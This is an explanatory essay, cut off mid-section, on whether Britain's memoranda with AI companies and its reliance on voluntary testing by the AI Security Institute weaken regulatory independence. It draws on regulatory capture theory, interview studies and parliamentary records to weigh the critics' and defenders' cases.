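# Whether partnerships with AI companies compromise governments' regulatory independence

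## The agreements, the testers and the regulators

In a partnership, a government and an AI company agree to cooperate on public services, investment, research or the testing of new models. They usually sign a memorandum of understanding, a statement of intentions that courts will not enforce. Britain has signed such agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the chip designer Nvidia since early 2025, and other governments have made similar ones. But a government may also have to regulate its partner. Regulatory independence is a government's ability to make and enforce rules on the merits, without the regulated companies or those with a stake in them deciding the outcome. Britain is a useful case because ministers have published the texts of their agreements and the state employs its own testers. Britain also still has no binding law for developers of the most powerful models,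 although Labour promised one in the manifesto on which it won office in 2024.

Those models are called frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Only a handful of companies build them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which MPs from three parties published on 18 November, distinguishes frontier models, which can serve many purposes, from conventional tools, which perform one task. This makes regulation awkward, because the same model may draft a tenancy letter, write software and advise on a rash, and a law about any one of these uses does not regulate the model itself. The MPs also noted that firms based in the United States and China develop most of the most advanced models, outside Britain's jurisdiction. Even Google DeepMind, whose laboratory is in London, entered its agreement as Google LLC of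 Mountain View, California.

### What the memoranda contain

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then the ministry responsible for AI, put much the same clause into all four agreements, saying that the arrangement is voluntary, has no legal force and does not affect other agreements. Either side can withdraw. A company that stops sharing a model breaks a promise but no law, and ministers remain free to buy a rival's product. More importantly for the dispute, none of the four makes any promise about how Britain will regulate the company, or whether it will. If the agreements weaken regulation, they do so through something other than their terms.

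| Company and date | Services for the state | Investment and research | Access for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Tools to help citizens use government services online | Work on supply chains, startups and universities | Continued research with the state's testers |
| Nvidia, June 2025 | None | Equipment and training for university telecoms research | None |
| OpenAI, July 2025 | AI for civil servants, small businesses and citizens | Possible role in new data centre zones | Possible programme for sharing technical information |
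| Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Gemini models for departments and schools | Automated laboratories, tools for scientists | "Priority technical access" to frontier models |

The three agreements with model developers put services for the state first. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), agreeing to explore how AI could help people find government information and services online. DSIT then chose Anthropic to help build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, beginning with help for people looking for work. Anthropic described the job as building on the memorandum. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) has wider and vaguer ambitions. They extend to justice, defence and security,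 and education technology, but most of the specific items are introduced with the words "may include". Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), the company may lend engineers to departments and will try to develop a version of its Gemini model grounded in England's national curriculum.

A company that helps a department work out what it needs has a head start when the department buys. The drafters evidently saw this. The Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda each have one sentence to the effect that the memorandum does not prejudice later procurement. The later Google DeepMind text has a fuller version, under which taking part will neither help nor hurt the company in any competition for contracts, and neither side intends to do anything that would create a conflict of interest in a future purchase. This is a statement of intent like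 the rest of the document, though general procurement law binds DSIT in any case.

The agreements contain almost no financial commitments on investment. OpenAI agreed to explore taking part in AI Growth Zones, areas that the government sets aside for data centres. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and NVIDIA on AI* (2025), NVIDIA offers British universities computing equipment, simulation tools and training for research on telecoms networks, including 6G, but the two sides leave resources and timetables to later agreements. Google DeepMind will support automated laboratories and give British scientists priority access to tools such as AlphaGenome, its model for interpreting DNA, but its agreement expressly creates no financial commitments.

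In its press release announcing the Google DeepMind agreement, DSIT (2025) also claimed that a technology pact between Britain and the United States had helped to secure more than £24.25 billion of private investment in British technology in November alone. DSIT stated in the notes to the release that the Google DeepMind memorandum includes no financial commitments. The memorandum and the investment are legally separate, but ministers chose to present them together, which suggests they hope good relations with the industry will bring investment.

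The agreements make only limited promises about testing, the part that matters most for regulation. Anthropic agreed to continue an existing research collaboration with the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models. OpenAI and DSIT wrote that they might expand an existing partnership with AISI to include a new programme for sharing technical information. Google DeepMind went furthest by promising priority technical access, but its agreement does not define "priority", list the models covered or mention release dates. Nor does it guarantee that testers can examine a model before the public can use it.

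AISI does see unreleased models, so its access must rest on arrangements outside these four documents. Some of those arrangements are set out in separate documents. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), published on the same day as DSIT's agreement with Google DeepMind, announced a separate memorandum between the company and the institute on safety research. The three agreements with model developers all treat cooperation with AISI as already under way. Because the testing relationship came before the memoranda on services and investment, defenders cannot credit those memoranda with Britain's early access to new models, and critics cannot treat every instance of testing as part of a commercial bargain.

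### Who tests and who regulates

The government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said in a speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), that it has over a hundred technical experts. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, a largely admiring account, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report that AISI's testers have found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. They add that AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and depends on the companies' goodwill.

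The AI Security Institute (AISI) is also less independent of government than a regulator is. It describes itself on its website as a directorate of a ministry (still listed as DSIT, which no longer exists), so its staff work for ministers. In July 2025 a parliamentarian asked whether the government planned to give the institute statutory powers, meaning powers that companies are legally required to comply with. The reply by the junior minister Feryal Clark, *AI Security Institute* (Clark, 2025), did not mention the institute. She wrote that existing expert regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use.

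By November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thought this insufficient. The MPs called AISI's work invaluable but said voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. They identified ten gaps in British arrangements, including the lack of a statutory power to obtain models and of any power to restrict or halt their deployment. No frontier AI law would stop a developer from releasing a model that AISI judged dangerous.

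The existing regulators divide their work by subject. Ofcom covers broadcasting and telecoms and enforces the Online Safety Act, which places duties on internet platforms. The ICO enforces data protection law. The Equality and Human Rights Commission deals with discrimination, the Financial Conduct Authority with banks and insurers, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency with medical devices, including software. Each deals with AI when it is used in its field, but none is responsible for frontier models as such.

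Narayan explained the logic to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, hearing transcript, 2026). He said the law treats AI like any other statistical method when it assigns liability, so developers already answer to data protection and equality law. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer and human rights lawyer, asked him which regulators could block an AI system before deployment if they found a serious risk in its design. He gave one example, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which sets conditions on automated decisions about people. In most other areas, he said, regulators check compliance after release, and AISI examines systems beforehand.

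The body that sees a new model first therefore cannot act on what it finds, while the bodies with power to act mostly get involved after the model is in use. Narayan's answer was that AISI often talks to Ofcom, so the testers' knowledge can inform enforcement. That helps only where a law already covers the harm, and other harms need new legislation. Narayan gave the committee the example of some AI chatbots, which fell outside the Online Safety Act because they neither connect users with one another nor search the live web. The government was seeking powers in a separate bill to bring them in.

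Ministers and Parliament make new law, and ministers, who also court the industry, do not regard the two jobs as opposed. In a February 2025 statement to MPs, *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025), Kyle described the government's plan for growth through AI and said that none of it was possible without reducing the risks. In late 2026 the government was open to legislation but had not committed to it. Narayan (2026) wrote in September to Liam Byrne, the chair of the business committee, that the government was keeping the full range of possible interventions under consideration. In his October speech, Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary". He did not announce a bill in the letter or the speech.

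### Who is in charge since DSIT closed

Until July 2026 one department, DSIT, signed the memoranda, housed AISI, shared oversight of Ofcom and was responsible for drafting any frontier AI law. Andy Burnham abolished it in his first week as prime minister, and its responsibilities, including AISI, went to three places.

The Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of government, took over responsibility for AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and AISI, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. AISI joined its new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, alongside an AI Taskforce led by Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser. The government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* says the Taskforce's remit is to transform public services and unlock growth.

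City AM's *'Phenomenal waste of time'* reported that the business department, renamed the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, took over science policy and the Sovereign AI Fund. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, cites Tom Loosemore, a co-founder of the Government Digital Service, as saying that the department also covers frontier and emerging technologies and the spread of AI through the economy. The culture department gained sole oversight of Ofcom. At first, nobody knew which department would sponsor the data protection regulator, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*.

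This formally separates the institute from the department that seeks inward investment, but the separation is weak in practice. Narayan holds posts in both the Cabinet Office and the business department, according to the address on a letter from another committee chair, Chi Onwurah, in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). AISI also shares an office and a senior official with a taskforce whose purpose is growth. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced in September that Leung would also be the Taskforce's security adviser. The appointment could bring safety concerns to where ministers set strategy, or it could draw the testers into promoting AI. Ball complains instead that AI policy is now split among so many departments that no one may be able to understand all of it.

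### Independence from whom

People who worry about Britain's regulatory independence often mean different things by it, and the remedies differ too.

Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* describes the most common worry, which is that a government that comes to depend on a company's tools will be more inclined to favour that company in its policies. This could happen even if no memorandum requires it. A statutory right to examine models would help, because officials would no longer need to stay on good terms with a company to see its work.

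Such a right would do little about pressure from the regulator's own ministers. Parliament made Ofcom a separate legal body so that politicians would not decide its cases, and AISI has no comparable status. A minister hoping for a new data centre could play down an awkward finding even if the company had never asked for a favour. The business committee, however, argued that the government, which is accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. On that view ministers should have the final say, and the danger is that they might make a decision to attract investment but present it as a judgement about safety.

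The remaining worry is about influence from a foreign government, in practice the United States. In the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* with Britain, known as the Technology Prosperity Deal, the two governments agreed to promote exports of AI chips, data centres and models, and to have AISI and its American counterpart work towards common standards and exchange staff. Lawyers at Pinsent Masons told the firm's news service, Out-Law News, that the deal could shape how British law and regulation develop. Google DeepMind agreed in its own memorandum to support the deal, so a company's agreement can have the same aims as a foreign government's. When a member of the human rights committee asked Narayan in February whether Britain was backing America at the expense of its other relationships, he called the United States a key ally and listed ministers he had just met in India, including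 those from Australia, France and Norway.

Critics argue that partnerships with AI companies leave governments less able to regulate those companies. They say contact, reliance on the companies' tools and hopes of investment soften oversight long before anyone drafts a rule, a process that scholars of regulation call capture. Defenders reply that officials who never work with the companies would be writing rules for systems they do not understand. A third group thinks the memoranda matter less than either side supposes, because a country that depends on frontier models from abroad, and on the goodwill of the government whose firms build them, has limited room to regulate no matter what it signs.

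## The case that partnerships soften oversight

Critics of Britain's agreements with AI companies rarely allege bribery or secret clauses. The memoranda promise nothing about regulation, so critics have to explain how the agreements could still soften it. They can draw on fifty years of work by economists, lawyers and political scientists on regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry uses its influence to shift regulation away from the public interest and towards its own.

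### How an industry captures its regulator

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry can use the state's power to compel people, which companies lack, to win subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back competing products or fix prices. His main example was the American quota on oil imports, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year. The industry would have been just as well off with $2.5 billion in cash, but refiners preferred the quota because they would have had to share the cash with every newcomer to the business.

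Consumers outnumber refiners, but Stigler argued that they can't vote down oil quotas because nobody holds a vote on them. People elect representatives with wide discretion, and few voters have any reason to study a single decision. In the version of the argument given by ProMarket (2021), an online journal from the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, a compact group of producers can organise to lobby, finance campaigns and offer politicians jobs afterwards, while consumers stay ignorant and unorganised.

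Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s. States allowed heavier lorries where farmers owned many of them, where railways ran long hauls and so had less to fear from road competition, and where roads were better. One would also expect a state that was simply looking after its roads to allow heavier lorries on better ones. Stigler concluded that industries as a rule acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit. That goes well beyond this evidence, and another essay in ProMarket calls overclaiming perhaps the paper's most notable weakness.

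Stigler's theory only partly fits frontier AI. A handful of companies have a large stake in any rule about their models, and the people a rule might protect are scattered and mostly unaware of it. But Stigler described industries that wanted regulation, especially rules that shut out rivals, while British critics complain that frontier developers face no binding law at all. Later scholars extended the theory to industries that get weak rules or none, an outcome that the political scientist Daniel Carpenter calls corrosive capture.

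Stigler also left open how an industry gets past officials whose job is to know better. The economists Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, built a model of this, which they published in its final form in 1991. It has three parties: a firm, an agency that supervises it, and Congress, which sets the terms for both. The firm produces q units at a cost of

C = (β − e)q

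where β depends on its technology and e is the effort its managers put into cutting costs. β is low if the firm is efficient and high if it is not. The firm knows which, but Congress sees only the total cost. An efficient firm can therefore pose as an inefficient one, take things easy, and collect payment for effort it never made.

The agency's job is to close this gap. With probability p it discovers β and obtains hard evidence, and otherwise it learns nothing. It cannot forge evidence, but it can hide what it found and tell Congress that its search failed. Suppose the firm would gain Δ from the agency's silence. Favours carry legal risk and officials have some sense of public duty, so a favour worth $1 to the agency costs the firm 1 + λ dollars. The firm can therefore offer the agency favours worth at most Δ/(1 + λ). Congress can make honest reporting worth at least that much to the agency,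 or it can reduce Δ through the terms it sets for the firm. Laffont and Tirole found that it will reduce Δ, for instance by letting the firm keep less of any cost savings. The firm then has less reason to cut costs, so the possibility of capture makes regulation worse even if no official accepts a favour.

These favours are seldom money. Laffont and Tirole list future jobs, personal friendships, help for the elected politicians who oversee the agency, and an industry holding back public criticism of the agency. A tester who depends on a company for early access to its next model has a similar reason to soften an awkward finding. The AI case looks worse than Laffont and Tirole's model in two respects. First, they treat p, the chance that the agency learns the truth, as fixed by the agency's budget, whereas an AI company that shares models voluntarily can lower p by showing less. Scholars call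 the result informational capture, in which the regulator knows only what companies choose to show it. Second, the model assumes that Congress wants the truth, which Laffont and Tirole admit is an oversimplification, and a minister counting on a company's investment may prefer not to hear it.

James Kwak, a legal scholar who studied financial regulation before the 2008 crash, described "cultural capture", which involves no exchange between officials and industry. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) divides it into three parts. Officials may see themselves as belonging to the same group as the people they regulate, may know them socially, or may look up to them. Such an official can be honest and still find the industry's arguments more sensible than they are.

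### What would count as proof

None of this proves that any particular government has weakened its oversight. Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that people diagnose capture far too readily, often from little more than a suggestive story. In 1892 the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president against trying to abolish the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because he expected it to come to share the railways' view. Scholars have long quoted his letter as evidence that the railways captured the commission, but it shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the outcome predicted.

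Carpenter and Moss also discuss examples closer to the British argument. In one, an economist noticed that large American textile firms had stopped asking for changes to a rule on cotton dust, and inferred that they valued the rule as a barrier to new competitors. Carpenter and Moss reply that a rule can also survive because of inertia, public support, or the difficulty of changing anything in American politics. The absence of a law can likewise have causes other than industry influence.

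Their standard asks a critic to set out what the public interest requires, in terms that others can dispute. The critic must then show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry's actions plausibly caused the move. Wei and colleagues adapt this into a definition of capture that requires both a policy outcome against the public interest and industry influence that produced it. Under this definition, failed lobbying is not capture, and neither is a bad policy that a government adopts without industry influence.

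Critics have an unusually clear starting point in Britain because, before taking office, Labour promised binding law for the most powerful models. But ministers can dispute what the public interest is. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of 17 interviews, but some people also named innovation and competitiveness. A minister who holds back a law to attract laboratories can claim to be serving those goals.

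### What the experts said

Wei and colleagues carried out the most careful study of the question for AI. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with people who work on AI policy. Two were current or former congressional staff, five came from universities or research organisations, and six worked for or led American civil society groups (a group of grantmakers counts as one interview). Three came from European think tanks and one from a British think tank. None worked at the time for a company that builds general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each a list of ways companies influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

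| Form of influence | Interviews, out of 17 | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which problems and remedies policymakers discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings and social events |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding and jobs that shape university research |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about models, or choosing which to release |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Deference to executives' expertise or prestige |
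| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles, joint events and ties with journalists |

These are counts of informed opinion from a small, non-random sample, and the list may have prompted some of the answers. They also concern the United States, a year before Britain signed its first memorandum. Most of the interviewees did not think that companies had captured American AI policy. Most worried about weak regulation or none, and only three discussed companies using rules against their competitors. So the study supports the critics' view that the danger is weak regulation, and their account of how companies exert pressure, but it does not establish that capture has happened.

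*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) takes a harsher view, identifying 27 patterns of corporate capture in news articles about major international AI events. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* likens the companies' methods to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. The catalogue is useful for recognising attempts at influence, but journalists write about lobbying when it is conspicuous, and a reported attempt does not show that a law changed.

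### Hoped-for investment

If the hope of investment softened regulation, one would expect to find cases where a company promised to build something, ministers retreated from a rule it disliked, and official papers connected the two. One would also expect companies that invested to get gentler treatment than companies that did not.

Critics have partial evidence that partnerships soften oversight. In *Starmer's race to AI-fy public services*, a fiercely critical article for the campaign group The Citizens, Narayanan (2025) reports that the technology industry committed £14 billion alongside the government's AI plan in January 2025, and that Kyle, as technology secretary, promised Amazon he would "advocate" for it with the Competition and Markets Authority while the authority was examining the company's business practices. The authority later dropped its investigations, and Doug Gurr, a former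 head of Amazon's British business, became its interim chair.

This is the critics' best example, because a minister offered to speak to a regulator on a company's behalf. But Narayanan gives no evidence that Kyle's offer or Gurr's arrival led the authority to drop anything, and a competition case can fail on its merits. Proving that either one influenced the authority would require its own papers, or a comparison with similar cases in which no minister took an interest.

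An older letter may tell us more about how ministers think. Donelan (2024), then the Conservative technology secretary, was replying to a House of Lords committee that had warned her about regulatory capture. She cited praise from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Microsoft's decision to open an AI hub in London, as signs that her approach to regulation was succeeding. An industry's approval is poor evidence that its regulation serves the public. A minister who counts it as success has already given companies some influence, which they can use without making threats. She wrote in April 2024, ten months before the first memorandum and under a different governing party. The partnerships therefore cannot have created this attitude, though they may be a product of it.

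Copyright is the clearest example of an outcome that favours AI companies at someone else's expense. In May 2024 the Lords committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, complained that the government's reluctance to act amounted to a de facto endorsement of what technology firms were doing, according to UK Parliament's *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model report*. Labour then proposed an exception that would let AI companies use protected works. After a long fight in the Lords, peers settled in June 2025 for a promised government report on the subject, according to Narayanan. The losers were publishers, musicians and writers, who have lawyers and trade bodies and could publicise the dispute. People whom a dangerous frontier model might harm have no trade body, and Stigler's reasoning suggests they would do worse.

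Ministers deny that they are trading safety for growth. Kyle may have been sincere when he assured MPs that growth depends on reducing the risks, but it is still unclear what he would do if a company objected to a particular rule.

### Information from the companies

If companies controlled what officials knew, they would shape the rules. Officials would adopt the companies' measures of danger, and definitions in draft laws would match those in company papers. Regulators would also fail to ask some questions because nobody outside the companies knew to ask them. The critics' theoretical case is strongest on this last point, but they have the least evidence for it, because no one can observe an unasked question.

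Wei's interviewees gave examples of visible company influence. OpenAI published less about GPT-4 than companies had released about earlier models. Anthropic wrote its own policy on when to hold back a dangerous model before legislators had written one, and some interviewees saw this as a way to set the terms for later law. The British interviewee described companies telling policymakers which AI risks mattered most. A former congressional staffer said that firms like to argue over technical details because they know the numbers better than anyone else in the room.

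Narayanan reports that in Britain, Kyle invited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, to "sense check" the government's AI policy, and that she knows of no similar invitation to a civil society group. She adds that the Department for Education drew up safety expectations for classroom AI with technology firms that might later sell to schools. The department said it had not yet hired any companies for its pilot scheme, but firms that help write a standard are unlikely to write one that their own products would fail.

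The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) reached a firmer conclusion than the interviewees. After hearing from 41 witnesses, peers called the risk of regulatory capture "real and growing". They thought it could result from lobbying, groupthink, or officials without technical knowledge relying on a narrow pool of private experts. They wanted outsiders to challenge policy during its development, officials to receive more technical training, and the government to consult the public on proposed standards.

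Many of the committee's witnesses worried about a different danger from the one critics of partnerships often have in mind. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI, told peers that exaggerated fears about safety could help the largest developers become a cartel under government protection. This is Stigler's kind of capture, in which strict rules keep out smaller rivals. The committee also wanted closer links between government and industry, with better safeguards, so its report does not oppose cooperation.

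Donelan replied that everyone joining the research unit of AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, had to declare conflicts of interest, which officials handled through a process that the ministry's top civil servant had approved. This process deals with experts who own shares in a developer, but not with a department that hears mainly from developers. Baroness Stowell (2024) wrote back on 2 May, welcoming the government's progress in general, but Computer Weekly reported that she also criticised its failure to guard against capture in key public bodies.

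### People and status

Critics worry that contact with companies may shift the judgement of officials and ministers. If it did, officials with past or prospective ties to a company would decide differently from colleagues without them, and ministers would change their views more often after meeting executives than after meeting anyone else. Nobody has made that comparison for Britain. The critics' evidence consists of counts of meetings and records of people moving between government and the companies.

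The count that Narayanan cites comes from the investigative outlet Democracy for Sale. Labour ministers held 161 meetings with representatives of big technology companies in their first six months in government, about six a week. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft accounted for 90 of them. These numbers are high, but they are hard to interpret without knowing how often the same ministers met banks, unions or consumer groups, and how many of the meetings were about AI. The six months also ended before Britain signed the Anthropic memorandum, though three of the five firms had ties to companies that later signed one. Google DeepMind belongs to Google, and the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee described OpenAI as backed by Microsoft and Anthropic as having relationships with Amazon and Google.

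One of Wei's interviewees pointed out that the industry's share of the registered meetings on AI that senior European Commission members held in 2023 was 77%. The EU still passed its AI Act, a binding law, though companies may have weakened it, as interviewees alleged. Critics therefore cannot conclude from Britain's meeting counts alone that industry access explains why Britain has no such law.

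The careers of former officials and ministers give critics a closer link to particular decisions. Two of Wei's interviewees independently brought up Cédric O, a former senior French official known for criticising the technology industry, who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the AI Act that would exempt it. Britain has had no case this specific. Rishi Sunak, who set up the AI Safety Institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in October 2025, under conditions that barred him from lobbying ministers for them until two years after he left office. George Osborne, chancellor until 2016, joined OpenAI that December to work on its relations with governments.

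Neither man was in office when Labour signed the memoranda, so their jobs cannot be a reward for signing them. Laffont and Tirole's reasoning depends instead on the expectations of those still in government, and serving ministers can see where their predecessors have gone. Nobody knows whether this has changed any minister's behaviour, and perhaps nobody could unless a minister admitted it.

Appointments from industry into government raise the same suspicion. Narayanan objects that Matt Clifford, who drafted the AI Opportunities Action Plan, had interests in almost 500 technology firms, and that his successor as the prime minister's adviser, Jade Leung, used to work at OpenAI. The Lords committee considered a similar case in 2024, that of Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI companies who became the first chair of the government's AI testing body. Peers found no suggestion of a link between his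 investments and changes in policy, but wanted the government to confirm publicly, within six months of such an appointment, that it had dealt with any conflicts. That is a modest request, given how many of the people who understand the models have worked for or invested in the companies that make them.

Kwak's subtler version, cultural capture, is harder to establish. People worried about status in seven of Wei's interviews, and one described elected officials wanting to be near "the cool tech CEO". Yet no interviewee suggested that regulators had come to identify with the AI industry, as Kwak thought bank regulators had with finance. Cultural capture usually takes years of shared work, and officials had hardly any AI regulation to work on.

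### Promises in place of law

The memoranda themselves matter most in the last channel, where a company's promise to share its models or behave responsibly makes a law look less urgent. If this were happening, ministers would mention voluntary commitments when asked why they had not legislated. Companies would offer new commitments whenever a bill came near, and those that broke them would face few consequences.

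Some of Wei's interviewees thought American companies were doing this with their published safety policies and the commitments they made at the White House in 2023. Wei and colleagues add that self-regulation can often be beneficial, and that they are not accusing companies of bad faith for taking part. The Lords committee said more bluntly that it would be naïve to rely on voluntary commitments from a few firms, since the government would be unable to respond if dangerous capabilities suddenly emerged. It wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models.

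Donelan answered that binding requirements on the most powerful systems might eventually be necessary, but that the government would not risk stifling innovation by legislating before it fully understood the risks and the remedies. This is a respectable reason for waiting, but it can justify waiting indefinitely, because the models keep changing and the companies hold much of the evidence the government would need.

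Since 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies how AI affects society, has argued that AISI cannot do its job with only voluntary access to models, and that it needs legal powers to examine them and to stop dangerous ones from reaching the public. The institute's 2025 survey with the Alan Turing Institute, *How do people feel about AI?*, found that 72% of the British public would be more comfortable with AI if there were laws and regulation, up from 62% in the previous survey. It also found that 88% thought it important that government or regulators could stop the use of products that pose a risk of serious harm.

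The polling helps critics with what is usually the hardest part of Carpenter and Moss's standard to meet, an account of the public interest that is independent of the critic's own opinion. But it does not show why there is still no law. Labour's promised bill has been delayed repeatedly since 2024, and pressure from companies is only one of several possible causes. Ministers say that they will legislate wherever necessary and that existing regulators already cover most uses of AI.

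A statute would not necessarily free the government from the companies' influence. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that legislators rushing to protect the public from AI may expose it to capture instead, because they know how little they understand and so turn for expertise to the dominant companies, which have interests of their own. Critics of partnership can accept this argument and still prefer a statute, because ministers already take the companies' advice, and a law with powers to demand information would at least oblige the companies to hand over evidence they can now withhold.

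## The case that partnerships make regulation better

Defenders of the partnerships agree with critics that AI companies know far more about their models than any official does. They conclude that the government needs its own people to test the models and ask the companies difficult questions. Officials who keep their distance will still need the information, but they will have to rely on what the companies tell them.

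### The information gap

*From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating frontier AI, argues that detailed rules work well where good safety measures already exist and policymakers know enough to specify them. Where developers know much more than regulators, it favours making developers work out what is safe, while regulators draw information and expertise from them. It calls a collaborative relationship vital for this. It also argues that developers need close oversight, because others may bear some of the harm their systems cause, and that regulators should guard against being captured by industry.

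*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) warns, as critics do, that rules built on private expertise may favour the companies. Reiss (2012), in a law review article about regulators in general, thought that scholars should stop using "capture" as an insult and find out when closeness to industry serves the public. Industry can help a regulator avoid unintended consequences, and she regarded the balance of benefits and harms as an empirical question.

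British ministers defend AISI as a check on the companies. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan (2026) said the government could not rely solely on developers to assess and manage the risks of their own products. AISI argued in 2024 that state testers are also uniquely placed to use national security information in judging a model's dangers. Access to an examination they could not carry out themselves may help explain why companies submit models without any legal duty to do so.

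### Responsive regulation

In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) offered a theory of how closeness between regulators and firms can help. They argued that a regulator does best by starting with persuasion, turning to harsher measures if the firm cheats, and easing off when the firm behaves again. They pictured the options as a pyramid. The regulator does most of its work at the base, with cheap and mild measures, and hardly ever uses the severe ones at the tip. The more severe those measures are, the less often the regulator will need them.

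Part of the argument rests on a game that John Scholz devised for pollution control. A firm can follow the purpose of the rules or evade them, and the agency can be flexible or enforce them to the letter. For each combination of choices, the game gives the amount of sulphur removed and the firm's costs in a year.

| | Agency is flexible | Agency insists on the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Firm honours the purpose | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
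| Firm evades | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

In a single round, each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, because evasion saves the firm $1 million and strictness gains the agency 25 tons. They therefore end up with 75 tons at a cost of $3 million, although both would prefer 100 tons at $2 million.

Repeated dealings can change this. Suppose the agency stays flexible until the firm evades, and is then strict for as long as the evasion lasts. A firm that starts evading saves $1 million in the first year and pays $1 million more than it needed to in every later year. If a dollar next year is worth δ dollars today, those later losses add up to δ + δ² + δ³ and so on, and evasion does not pay when

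δ/(1 − δ) > 1,

which is true whenever δ is above one half. Few firms discount the future that steeply, so cooperation should last, provided the agency really will turn strict.

Ayres and Braithwaite then let the agency care about the firm, by giving it a payoff of

(1 − α)A + αF

where A is the payoff to an agency that cares only about the public, F is the firm's payoff, and α measures capture, from 0 for none to 1 for an agency that wants exactly what the firm wants. Suppose, for illustration, that each side gets 4 from cooperation and 2 from conflict, and that a side that exploits a cooperative partner gets 5 and leaves the partner with 0. An agency that tolerates evasion then gets 5α, while one that turns strict gets 2. Once α passes 0.4 the agency stops punishing, and the firm can evade every year. Between 0.2 and 0.4 it still punishes evasion, but it no longer gains by being needlessly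 strict with a firm that behaves well. A mildly sympathetic official can therefore regulate better than a hostile one, and Ayres and Braithwaite count capture of this kind as beneficial. But friendly contact tends to raise α, and outsiders would struggle to tell when it has gone too far.

According to *Tripartism* (2018), the usual remedies for capture also make cooperation harder. They include limiting officials' discretion, giving one agency several industries to oversee, and rotating staff. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed bringing in a public-interest group as a third party. The group would see all the information the regulator sees, take part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and have the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute. Their simplest example is workplace safety. An elected union representative accompanies the inspector, attends the meetings, receives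 the report, and can bring a case if the inspector wrongly declines to. Most Australian states had recently moved in this direction. Rival groups must be able to compete for the role, or the firm could win over the public-interest group too.

Braithwaite is blunter in *Responsive regulation*, a later summary on his website, where he argues that without a third party, money will capture and corrupt regulation. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, an early critique, doubts that a third party would prevent this, because interest groups exert influence in subtler ways than Ayres and Braithwaite allowed for.

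Britain left third parties out of its version, which defenders who rely on this theory have to account for. The memoranda give outside groups no role, and no frontier AI law entitles them to see what AISI sees or to take a developer to court over it. Including them would also be difficult in practice, because much of what AISI learns concerns ways to defeat a model's safeguards, and sharing that widely would help attackers. A few vetted groups, bound to secrecy, could do part of the job, though they could not easily explain to the public what had worried them.

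### Embedded autonomy

The sociologist Peter Evans reached a similar idea by studying industrial development. In *Embedded Autonomy* (1995), he asked why Korea had built a stronger computer industry than Brazil or India during the 1970s and 1980s, when all three governments were trying to. He attributed this partly to how the Korean state was organised. It chose officials on merit and rewarded long careers, so they were loyal to the organisation and could look beyond any one firm's interests. They also had dense ties to industry, through which they and the firms kept renegotiating goals and policies.

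Evans thought that officials needed both close contact with industry and a strong organisation. Officials cut off from industry would lack information and could not rely on firms to carry out their plans. Those with many contacts but no strong organisation behind them could not rise above the individual interests of the firms they dealt with.

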